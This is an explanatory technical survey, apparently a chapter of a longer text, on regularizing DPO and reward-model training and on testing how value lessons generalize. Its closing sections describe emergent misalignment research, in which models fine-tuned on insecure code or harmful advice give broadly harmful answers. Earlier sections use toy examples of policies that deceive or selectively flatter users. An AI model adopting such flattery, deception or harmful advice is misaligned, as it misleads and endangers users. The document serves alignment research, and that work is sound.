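Lambert's textbook says that β sets DPO's KL distance explicitly, because training steps towards the exact solution for that β. But for pairs with one label the solution is at an infinite margin, so the distance depends on how far training gets. β affects that too, as the gradient of the loss for one pair makes clear:

−β × σ(−β × margin) × ( gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected) )

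At the start, the first two factors multiply to β/2, so with plain gradient descent, a tenth of the β makes the initial steps a tenth as large. Later, a smaller β lets the pair keep affecting the model for longer, because the loss doesn't get close to zero until the margin is much larger. The next table gives the margin on a single pair under plain gradient descent. The amount of training is the number of steps times the learning rate times the squared length of the bracketed difference, which the calculation holds fixed.

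| Amount of training | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 457 | 92 | 13.8 |

In a short run the smallest β moves the policy least, and in a long run it moves the policy most.

A short run might therefore explain why a smaller β led to less drift in Bhatia and colleagues' DPO experiments, but the optimizer makes this doubtful. Researchers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor such as β mostly cancels out. Bhatia and colleagues report using Adam for their supervised and PPO runs, and probably used it or a similar optimizer for DPO. With Adam, a smaller β should move the policy at least as far from its starting point as a larger one would.

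Other experiments fit that expectation better. In the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues described earlier, DPO's results got worse at β = 0.005, sometimes badly. The *Value Drifts* finding may be specific to its set-up, which used about 890 steps at an unusually high learning rate for DPO. Developers can check how far β let a policy move by sampling fresh responses from it and measuring the KL divergence.

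### Implicit and explicit reward models

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how DPO policies generalize to unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained using a separate reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) answer part of this question in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model scores a response by taking the dot product of a learned weight vector and the network's internal state after the whole response. An implicit reward model uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score, which is the quantity that DPO trains. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

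Suppose training takes one step on a pair, and consider the reward of some new response. To keep the algebra manageable, Razin and colleagues hold the internal states fixed and train only the last layer. For the explicit model,

change in reward = η g × ⟨ h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

Here h is the internal state after a prompt and response, η is the learning rate, g is larger when the model ranks the pair badly, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The new response gains if its internal state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. Since these states encode much of a text's meaning, a response can gain without sharing any words with the chosen one.

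For the implicit model,

change in reward ≈ η g β² × [ Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(chosen) ⟨ hₖ(new), hₗ(chosen) ⟩ − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(rejected) ⟨ hₖ(new), hₗ(rejected) ⟩ ]

The sums run over every position k in the new response and every position l in the training response, and each h is the internal state just before that position. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens there:

ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the training context) − P(training token in the new context) + overlap

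The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the product of the two contexts' next-token probabilities. If both contexts give "Yes" 50%, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%, the overlap is 0.42. If the chosen and new responses both have "Yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new one has "Sure" instead, ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and similar internal states now make the new response less likely. Because probabilities sum to 1, making "Yes" more likely takes probability from "Sure", even though they mean the same thing. For rejected responses the sign is reversed, so a rewording of a rejected answer can become more likely.

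Razin and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming fixed internal states, one-token training responses, a small enough learning rate and a training set that both the implicit and explicit models can fit. Both models then fit the training set perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, however long training lasts. This is because training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" changes the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" by equal amounts, so their implicit rewards stay tied. The explicit model eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the widest-margin boundary between chosen and rejected internal states ranks it correctly.

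Razin and colleagues then tested real models, training all the weights. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then paraphrased them all for the test. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit ones had about 0.02, far worse than guessing. Training the implicit models to prefer agreement in the original wordings had made them favour disagreement in the paraphrases.

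The gap was smaller with ordinary data, and sometimes reversed. The next table averages over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
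| RewardMATH | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit model did 10 points better when both models were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, so a reliance on wording can't fully explain the results. Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. In the last row, neither model did much better than chance.

They also rule out the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. The implicit model recognized routes that visit every point of a network exactly once with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, but it generated no correct routes.

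The paraphrase test is the most relevant result for a developer with a few hundred pairs about a value. If every chosen response expresses doubt with "it is hard to say", DPO may teach the model that phrase and make other honest expressions of doubt less likely. Varying how the pairs express the value should reduce this risk. The developer could also train an explicit reward model on the pairs and use it to score new responses.

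### Starting weights, step count and adapters

Even when the loss barely restrains the policy, training starts from the reference model's weights and moves them in small steps. This favours policies that are easy to reach from there, which need not be the ones with the smallest KL divergence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well measures of weight change predicted how much a network forgot in a small image-classification task. Three such measures explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence explained 96%. Some networks forgot little despite large weight changes, and others forgot a lot despite small ones.

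The number of steps also acts as a prior. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They treat DPO, IPO and SLiC, a hinge-loss method, as one family. At a margin of zero, all three losses push the policy in the same direction and differ only in strength, so for a short run the choice of loss matters less than when to stop. Their guarantee allows a training time proportional to 1/β², the same scaling as in the table of margins.

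Im and Li prove that, when the data separate well, such a policy ranks new pairs almost perfectly even if many labels are wrong. The tolerable error rate is one half minus a term proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. That square root is 0.14 for 300 pairs and 0.014 for 60,000, so the tolerable error rate is much lower for a small dataset. The proof assumes an idealized distribution of internal states, which Im and Li checked against Llama-3.1-8B.

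Many developers train a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights. The adapter adds a product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. As a prior, the adapter rules out weight changes above its rank and doesn't penalize any others. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the weights, every method they tried produced full-rank changes, so a low-rank adapter can't reproduce those solutions exactly.

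A low-rank update can still change a model's behaviour a lot. For example, adding a rank-one matrix to the final layer can raise the score of "Sure" after every prompt that produces a certain kind of internal state, which may be enough to turn refusals into compliance. So finding out how much the behaviour changed requires testing the model, not just checking the adapter's rank.

An earlier study found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity, in their own runs, to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to register very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

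### Training on the model's own samples

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, it preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence also predicted forgetting in the language models (R² = 0.71), though less accurately than in the image task.

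The two methods differ in where the responses come from and in whether training also makes bad responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Source of responses | Pushes down wrong answers | KL divergence from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | The current policy | Yes | Small |
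| Imitating the policy's own correct answers | The current policy | No | Small |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside data | No | Large |
| SimPO, without length normalization | Outside data | Yes | Large |

The results depended on where the responses came from, not on whether training used wrong answers. This is directly relevant to DPO, which also trains on a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses.

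Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency to settle on the nearest solution "RL's Razor", and prove it for rewards of 0 or 1 under idealized conditions. The main step shows that sampling from a model and keeping only the successes gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that model among all those that always succeed. If success means not flattering, this gives 90% candour and 10% deception for business plans, the same policy that an explicit KL penalty favoured earlier.

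Ordinary gradient steps need not reach that policy. If each kind of reply has its own score, exact gradient ascent on the average reward raises the probability of common successful replies faster than that of rare ones. By the time flattery has fallen to 2%, the policy is about 97% candid and less than 1% deceptive. The policy closest to the reference model with as little flattery is 88% candid and 10% deceptive. Gradient ascent's policy has a KL divergence from the reference model only about 0.08 nats larger. Two policies can thus be almost equally close to the reference model even though one deceives more than ten times as often as the other.

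Training can limit forgetting without reinforcement learning. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could compute the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. The benefit depends on the distribution the model learns, so a developer can get much of the benefit by choosing examples the reference model might have written.

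Sampling preference pairs from the reference model only once may not be enough. The pairs that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often came from the model's own replies, sampled before training began, so they didn't reflect its increasing compliance during training. Sampling new replies at every step would have added compliant ones to the data as soon as they became at all frequent, and the judge would have marked them as worse than refusals.

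## Penalizing change in internal representations

A KL penalty compares the probabilities that two models assign to text, while a representation-level regularizer compares the activations inside the two networks. A representation-level regularizer can therefore penalize changes that don't affect the output, and it penalizes the changes that do by different amounts than a KL penalty would.

### Hidden states and the output matrix

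Each layer of a language model computes a vector called a hidden state for every token the model reads. In Llama-3-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. To compute the probabilities for the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state, h, by an output matrix U, whose rows u are the tokens' unembeddings. This gives every token a score. The model then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one.

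The log-odds between two tokens a and b are therefore linear in the hidden state, as Jafari, Xue and Salim note in *MetaSteer* (2026):

log P(a) − log P(b) = h · (u_a − u_b)

To raise the log-odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by g, training has to move h. The shortest move that does this is in the direction of the "Sure" unembedding minus the "Sorry" unembedding, and its length is g divided by the length of that difference.

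### A squared-distance penalty as a prior

The simplest representation-level penalty is λ‖h − h_ref‖², where h and h_ref are the hidden states of the policy and the reference model on the same text. The corresponding prior weight, exp(−λ‖h − h_ref‖²), is a Gaussian centred on the reference model's activations, with variance 1/(2λ) in every direction, regardless of what the direction represents.

KL divergence does not. Suppose the hidden state moves by a small vector d, which changes the tokens' scores by s = Ud. If p is the reference model's next-token distribution, the policy's probability for token i is now proportional to pᵢ exp(sᵢ), and

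KL(π_ref ‖ π) = log Σ pᵢ exp(sᵢ) − Σ pᵢ sᵢ

For small s, the first term is approximately the mean of s plus half its variance, both computed with the probabilities p. The mean cancels, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ [ Σ pᵢ sᵢ² − (Σ pᵢ sᵢ)² ] = ½ d′U′( diag(p) − pp′ )Ud

Here a prime marks a transpose, and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. In either direction, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is approximately half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

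The variance of the score changes, weighted by token probability, is zero if every token's score changes by the same amount and tiny if only the scores of very unlikely tokens change. The second case matters more because a language model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions, so normally no direction in the hidden space shifts all scores equally. If only ten tokens are at all likely at some position, the KL divergence there depends almost entirely on nine differences between their scores. In a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, KL therefore barely penalizes changes in the other 4,087 directions, while squared distance penalizes them in full.

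The next table compares exact values for a model that chooses only between "Sure" and "Sorry", whose unembeddings are 2 units apart. Each squared distance is for the shortest move that produces the change.

| Change | Squared distance | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" rises from 1% to 50% | 5.3 | 1.61 |
| "Sure" rises from 50% to 99% | 5.3 | 0.64 |
| "Sure" falls from 1% to 0.01% | 5.3 | 0.01 |
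| The state moves 5 units without affecting the odds | 25 | 0 |

In the first three rows, squared distance depends only on how far the log-odds move, so making a rare act of compliance a hundred times rarer incurs the same penalty as making it happen half the time. KL barely penalizes making it rarer, so it suits a developer who wants to make rare bad behaviour even rarer.

### Similar outputs from different networks

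If training doubled every hidden state and halved the output matrix, the policy would stay the same, but the squared distance would be large. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) discusses the limits of such differences. If two networks give identical probabilities and their vectors span the whole hidden space, their last hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map, with a matching change in the unembeddings. Freezing the output matrix during training prevents that matching change.

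When two networks' probabilities are close but not equal, their hidden states can differ much more. Nielsen and colleagues prove this with a construction in which each text's hidden state is closest in direction to the unembedding of its most likely next token. In a second network, the unembeddings are shuffled and the hidden states are moved with them, so each text keeps its most likely token but the tokens have new neighbours. Lengthening all the unembeddings then makes both networks nearly certain of the same tokens, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the hidden states stay as different as before. The researchers also trained image classifiers that had quite different representations despite similar accuracy.

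Which representations lie near each other matters for a model's values, because the directions of the unembeddings help determine which other tokens gain probability when the model trains on a preference pair, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments on likelihood displacement. Two models with a tiny KL divergence between them could therefore respond quite differently to the same new pair.

### Matching distributions of activations

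*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* introduces GANPO, which compares the overall distributions of hidden states instead of measuring the distance on each text. Its motivation is that token overlap is a poor guide to meaning. For example, "Hi there" shares more tokens with "Hit there" than with "Good morning to you", even though the two greetings are closer in meaning.

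At each training step, the policy and the frozen reference model both process the chosen and rejected responses in a batch. A discriminator, a small Transformer, learns to distinguish the policy's last-layer states on chosen responses from the reference model's. A second discriminator does the same for rejected responses. The policy minimizes its usual preference loss plus a term that falls when the discriminators misclassify its states as the reference model's.

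With an ideal discriminator, this kind of term measures a divergence that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. But GANPO's discriminators also learn a second task. The first discriminator, for example, learns to score the policy's states on chosen responses above the reference model's states on rejected ones. The term the policy minimizes is therefore only loosely a divergence.

The researchers trained two models on UltraFeedback, with these win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length:

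| Model | DPO | DPO with GANPO | SimPO | SimPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.79 | 29.69 | 36.03 | 36.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.34 | 33.87 | 48.31 | 50.48 |

The paper's text gives the first gain as 1.41 points, but that is the gain without the length correction. The length-corrected gain, calculated from the table, is 1.90 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so the sampling error of a single score is roughly 1.6 points. None of the four gains is conclusive alone, though all are in the same direction.

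The temperature tests showed a clearer difference. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the DPO-trained Gemma model lost nearly 20% in accuracy at following precise instructions, while the GANPO model's accuracy fell less. GANPO's lead over DPO in general response quality also widened at temperatures of 1 and above. The approximation for KL suggests a reason. At ordinary temperatures, the scores of unlikely tokens barely affect the output distribution, so training can change them with little effect on KL, but a constraint on hidden states limits those changes too.

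Replacing GANPO's Transformer critic with a plain squared-error critic gave a win rate of 27.03 on Gemma, slightly below that of DPO alone. So GANPO's results don't support adding a simple squared-distance penalty to a policy's training.

The GANPO paper acknowledges that the method may inherit flaws in the reference model's representations. It argues against using a stronger model as the anchor, because that model's activations would differ so much that the discriminators would learn superficial differences in style.

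Comparing distributions also raises the question of swaps between prompts. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state measures candour. In the reference model, it is +1 on the medical half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, which are about business plans. The table compares squared distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original form of discriminator training measures.

| Policy's values | Average squared distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence, in nats |
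|---|---|---|
| −1 on medical prompts, +1 on business plans | 4 | 0 |
| +1 on all prompts | 2 | 0.22 |
| +3 on all prompts | 10 | 0.69 |

The first policy swaps the two behaviours, but comparing the distributions shows no change. The last policy moves to values the reference model never uses, so the divergence is already at its maximum, and moving further, to +30, would not increase it.

GANPO would probably detect a swap as crude as this one. Its discriminators take whole sequences of hidden states as input, which also encode the topic, so the hidden states for candid answers about business plans would be unusual. Swaps between prompts with similar hidden states would be harder to detect. For instance, a policy might become candid with one group of users and flattering with another. The paper reports no test of this, so a developer who uses GANPO should also compare behaviour prompt by prompt.

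### Tying a reward model to a frozen copy

A reward model outputs a score instead of text, so it has no next-token distribution to regularize. But it computes that score from its last hidden state, which a developer can keep near its original value. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with ANCHOR, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the squared distance between the reward model's last-layer states and those of a frozen copy, averaged over the response's tokens and the vector's entries.

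Le and colleagues tested the method on reward models that learn from a weaker model's judgments. They trained a small model on the original preference labels in half of a dataset, then used it to label the other half for training a larger model. They tested the larger model on that dataset and on others of the same broad kind. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on preference pairs after training on HelpSteer3, a dataset about helpfulness.

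| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, the teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 8B, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Llama 8B, teacher's labels with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 8B, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 1.7B, the teacher | 75.7% | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen 8B, teacher's labels | 72.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
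| Qwen 8B, teacher's labels with ANCHOR | 76.1% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 8B, original labels | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |

For Llama, anchoring recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on weak labels. For Qwen, it helped on two datasets but lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful below the teacher's. Training on the original labels also left Qwen below its teacher on that dataset, so the shortfall seems partly due to differences between HelpSteer3's preferences and Anthropic Helpful's.

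Across all the datasets, ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods. Many of these comparisons overlap, because two of the three measures are identical whenever accuracy on the training dataset hasn't fallen below the teacher's, so the average gap on unfamiliar datasets is more informative. On those datasets, large models were 6.4 points less accurate without anchoring than models trained on the test dataset's own labels, and 5.5 points less accurate with it. Training on the original labels from the training dataset would still leave a gap of 5.2 points. Anchoring therefore removed most of the loss from weak labels but not the loss from the change of dataset.

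Le and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the smallest did best or tied for best in all nine comparisons. The anchored model that performed best was not the one whose representations stayed closest to the original. At 0.0001, moving every entry of the hidden states by 1 on both responses adds only 0.0002 to the loss. Whether this is a weak prior depends on how large the activations usually are.

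They also compared ANCHOR with L2-SP, which penalizes the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the best version of L2-SP improved on the teacher by 9.0 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 7.9 for ANCHOR. On Anthropic Helpful, however, L2-SP improved by only 4.2 points, compared with ANCHOR's 8.2.

### Keeping a reward model able to write

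In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) keep the language model's output layer next to the new layer that computes the reward. While the reward layer learns from preference pairs, the network must also keep predicting text from the same hidden states. This regularizes the hidden states without measuring any distance between them. In the simplest and most stable version, the network predicts the chosen responses, and the text-prediction loss has a weight of 0.01.

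This prior favours hidden states from which the network can still write good responses. The reward layer can still use directions that hardly affect likely tokens, whereas ANCHOR penalizes movement along them too. The added loss also pulls the network towards the chosen responses, not strictly towards its original state.

The benefit was large when preference data were scarce. The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on HHH-Alignment, which differs from the training data and tests judgments about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

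| Preference pairs | Network frozen, reward layer trained | Ordinary training | With the text-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training made the model less accurate on this test than leaving the network frozen did, but more accurate on new pairs from the training source. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to the new reward layer, which starts with random weights, so early training distorts useful features to suit it. They didn't test training on a few hundred pairs, which could distort the features more or might be too short to distort them much.

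They then used the reward models to train policies by PPO with no KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's quality, as scored by a stronger reward model, soon began to fall while the reward it was trained on kept rising. With the regularized reward model, both rose. Regularizing the reward model can thus partly replace the usual penalty on the policy.

### Penalties on sparse features

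A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these directions, called features, as concepts such as flattery or a programming language. A regularizer can then penalize changes in chosen features instead of in every direction.

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called FPO. It sums each feature's activity over a response, takes the most active features in either model and penalizes the squared differences between the two models' sums. As in the second version of TDPO, only the divergence on rejected responses restrains training. Because FPO compares sums, a feature's activity can move from the first sentence to the last without penalty. FPO also doesn't penalize changes in less active features or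 in anything the dictionary doesn't capture.

FPO was close to its rivals in general quality. Its responses beat DPO's in 51.7% of length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 comparisons for a 2-billion-parameter model and 51.0% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Its main advantage was that it needed about 17% less memory than TDPO's second version.

Yin and colleagues also applied the constraint to features for particular concepts.

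| Constrained features | Measure | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Successful attacks | 30% | 80% |
| Harm | Successful attacks | 30% | 5% |
| French | Output in French | 80% | 3% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive output | 65% | 5% |
| Negative sentiment | Positive output | 65% | 93% |

Constraining the safety features made attacks far more successful, even though a developer might do it to protect those features. One explanation is that the reference model was unsafe and the constraint stopped the trained model from learning to be safe. That doesn't fit the sentiment results so well, because the same reference model can't produce positive text both 5% and 93% of the time. The constraint appears to suppress the chosen features more than it preserves them. Anyone who uses such a penalty should measure its effect on behaviour before relying on the features'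 names.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, confined the entire change to sparse features. They froze two Gemma models and trained an adapter for each to raise or lower features at one layer, using the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback. They also penalized the total size of the adjustments, which favours changing few features. The adapters still adjusted an average of 95 features per token in the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

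The researchers tested which adjustments mattered by switching off the ones to "alignment" features, such as honesty and safety, and then the ones to "style" features, such as lists and punctuation.

| Adjustments switched off | Preference loss, 2B model | Preference loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapters fitted the preferences mostly through style, which agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the two responses in most UltraFeedback pairs take nearly the same stance. An automated pipeline sorted the features, with only moderate to good agreement with human labels, but sorting errors can't easily explain a gap as large as the 2B model's.

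Restricting change to interpretable features didn't protect the models' other abilities. The 9B model's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.7 to zero, perhaps because the adjusted features also served mathematical reasoning. *SparseRM* (2025) applies a similar restriction to the reward model, training it only on preference-related directions from a sparse autoencoder. A value missing from the autoencoder's dictionary would then be hard to reward.

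### Which changes need only a short move

A penalty on hidden states is likely to penalize paraphrases less than changes of meaning if it compares the states of finished responses that each model wrote, since two paraphrases tend to have similar states. GANPO, ANCHOR and FPO instead have both models read the same responses from a dataset, so they never compare a response with its paraphrase.

On fixed text, the last hidden state has to move whenever the odds between two possible next tokens change, and it has to move further if their unembeddings are similar. Suppose the unembeddings of "Sure" and "Sorry" are 2 units apart, while those of "Sure" and "Certainly" are only 1 unit apart. For the same change in log-odds, the squared distance the hidden state has to move is then four times as large for the harmless rewording as for the shift from refusal to compliance. Penalizing a middle layer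 may avoid this, because its states are less closely tied to the next word.

Translation can incur a small penalty for a different reason. If the dataset is in English, a policy that now answers in French needs a different hidden state mainly at the first token, because the English text after it leads both networks to continue in English. A penalty on sparse features can still be large, as the results for French suggest, since models also represent which language they are using.

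Learning a new concept usually incurs a larger penalty because the policy has to produce hidden states unlike any the reference model had. These states are far from the reference model's in squared distance and easy for a discriminator to detect. The exception is a penalty on sparse features, which may miss a concept that its dictionary lacks.

Many changes in a model's values require no new concept. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common hypothesis that models represent refusal, emotion and sentiment in a small number of directions. To find such a direction, researchers subtract a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains that adding this vector to the hidden states can steer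 a model towards or away from harmful requests. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the log-odds of a preference as depending on how far the added vector points along a preference direction. In this account, a vector at right angles to that direction has no effect, and any vector's effect weakens once the hidden state has moved far.

When the direction already exists, the move can be very short. If the unembeddings are 2 units apart, raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 99% moves one hidden state by 4.6 units, a squared distance of 21. Averaging this over 200 tokens and 4,096 entries, as ANCHOR does, gives 0.00003, which is negligible even with a coefficient of 1. The KL penalty for the same change is 4.5 nats, or 0.45 units of reward at β = 0.1. An averaged penalty on activations would therefore do almost nothing to stop a model from abandoning its refusals. Summing over tokens and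 entries avoids this dilution.

Jafari and colleagues report an argument by Raina and colleagues that DPO acts much like adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. They caution that this is an approximation for small changes. The exact formula applies only where the chosen and rejected responses first differ, and the direction changes with the pair of tokens. In their own experiments, they trained adapters whose effect could vary with the context. The average shift was close to a standard steering vector for some concepts but not others.

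A squared-distance penalty doesn't favour moving hidden states in a shared direction. Moving every prompt's hidden state 2 units the same way incurs the same penalty as moving each one 2 units in its own direction. If training does shift a value uniformly, the more likely reason is that a small weight update, such as a low-rank adapter's, can easily add the same vector on many prompts.

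## Testing how far a lesson about values spreads

A developer can calculate which policies a regularizer favours, but the network and the optimizer also affect how far a lesson spreads, so the trained model needs testing. Take again the example of 300 preference pairs about health, in which every chosen response admits uncertainty. A developer who trains on them should measure five things:

1. The trained behaviour, meaning how often the model admits uncertainty on new health questions.
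2. Paraphrases: whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether it can express doubt in words that the pairs never used.
3. The same value in other domains, such as tax or car repair.
4. Unrelated values, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving candid feedback.
5. A harmless new task unlike anything the reference model does, such as arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped.

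The new task needs its own training run, with the same reference model, regularizer and coefficient. The other four measurements use the model trained on the pairs. The developer should repeat all five on the reference model and on models trained without the regularizer.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence on how values spread comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later researchers got the same effect with bad medical, financial and legal advice. They usually ask the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned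 if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Soligo and colleagues investigated why the lesson spreads. They found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one domain, but that general misbehaviour fits the training data better for the same size of weight change. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore has a prior that favours the general policy. They used a KL penalty to train the narrow policy, but a little more training without the penalty made the misbehaviour general, so developers should repeat the test after any later training.

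In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets. In most cases, the lower the loss on the narrow data, the more misaligned the model was elsewhere. They then varied the learning-rate schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples.

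A regularizer can thus appear to limit how far a lesson spreads when it has only stopped the model from learning the lesson. A fairer test compares the regularized model with an unregularized one whose training was stopped early, when it showed the trained behaviour as often as the regularized model does. If the two models also behave alike in other domains, the regularizer limited the spread no more than stopping early did.

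### From imitation to preference pairs

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates harmful answers. Puri and Prakash (2026) show in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that preference training can give different results. They wrote 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions and 1,000 pairs to financial questions, and marked the harmful answer in each pair as chosen. They trained three models on each set: a language model using DPO at β = 0.1, a language model that imitated the chosen answers, and an explicit reward model. The table shows how often each model trained on the medical set preferred the harmful answer in new pairs from eight domains. For language models, preferring an answer means giving it a higher average log-probability per token.

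| Model family | Language model before training | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

Before this training, the reward models never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards they did in all eight domains, but the Llama model's overall score on a standard reward-model benchmark fell by only 5 points. A benchmark therefore can't replace testing other domains directly.

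DPO changed the Llama model's preferences more than imitation did, but it had less effect on what the models wrote. After DPO, none of 800 answers to the usual open questions was misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% after imitation. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the two given responses. A developer should measure both the model's own answers and the probabilities it gives to fixed pairs. Finding no misaligned answers to open questions also shows little about how far the training spread unless the model gives harmful answers in the trained domain.

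Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash cite a finding by Jørgenvåg and colleagues that, with a language model as grader, it can cause more than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of samples. The pattern of spread also depends on the training method. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models towards 24 traits, using either 50 demonstrations or reinforcement learning. The side effects of fine-tuning on demonstrations correlated at 0.71 across models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning.

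Someone training on preference pairs can reuse the five measurements and their controls from the fine-tuning experiments, but the rates of misbehaviour and the best coefficients don't transfer. The ranking of regularizers is a reasonable first guess that needs checking.

### Controls and test questions

Some changes come from fine-tuning itself, whatever the lesson. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and found that it moved one Qwen model back towards its pretrained version. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment even after training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. The test therefore needs a control model trained in the same way on a harmless lesson. Puri and Prakash trained theirs on pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer one was chosen. The resulting reward model scored harmful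 advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, so a similar figure after harmful training would have been little evidence that the lesson had spread.

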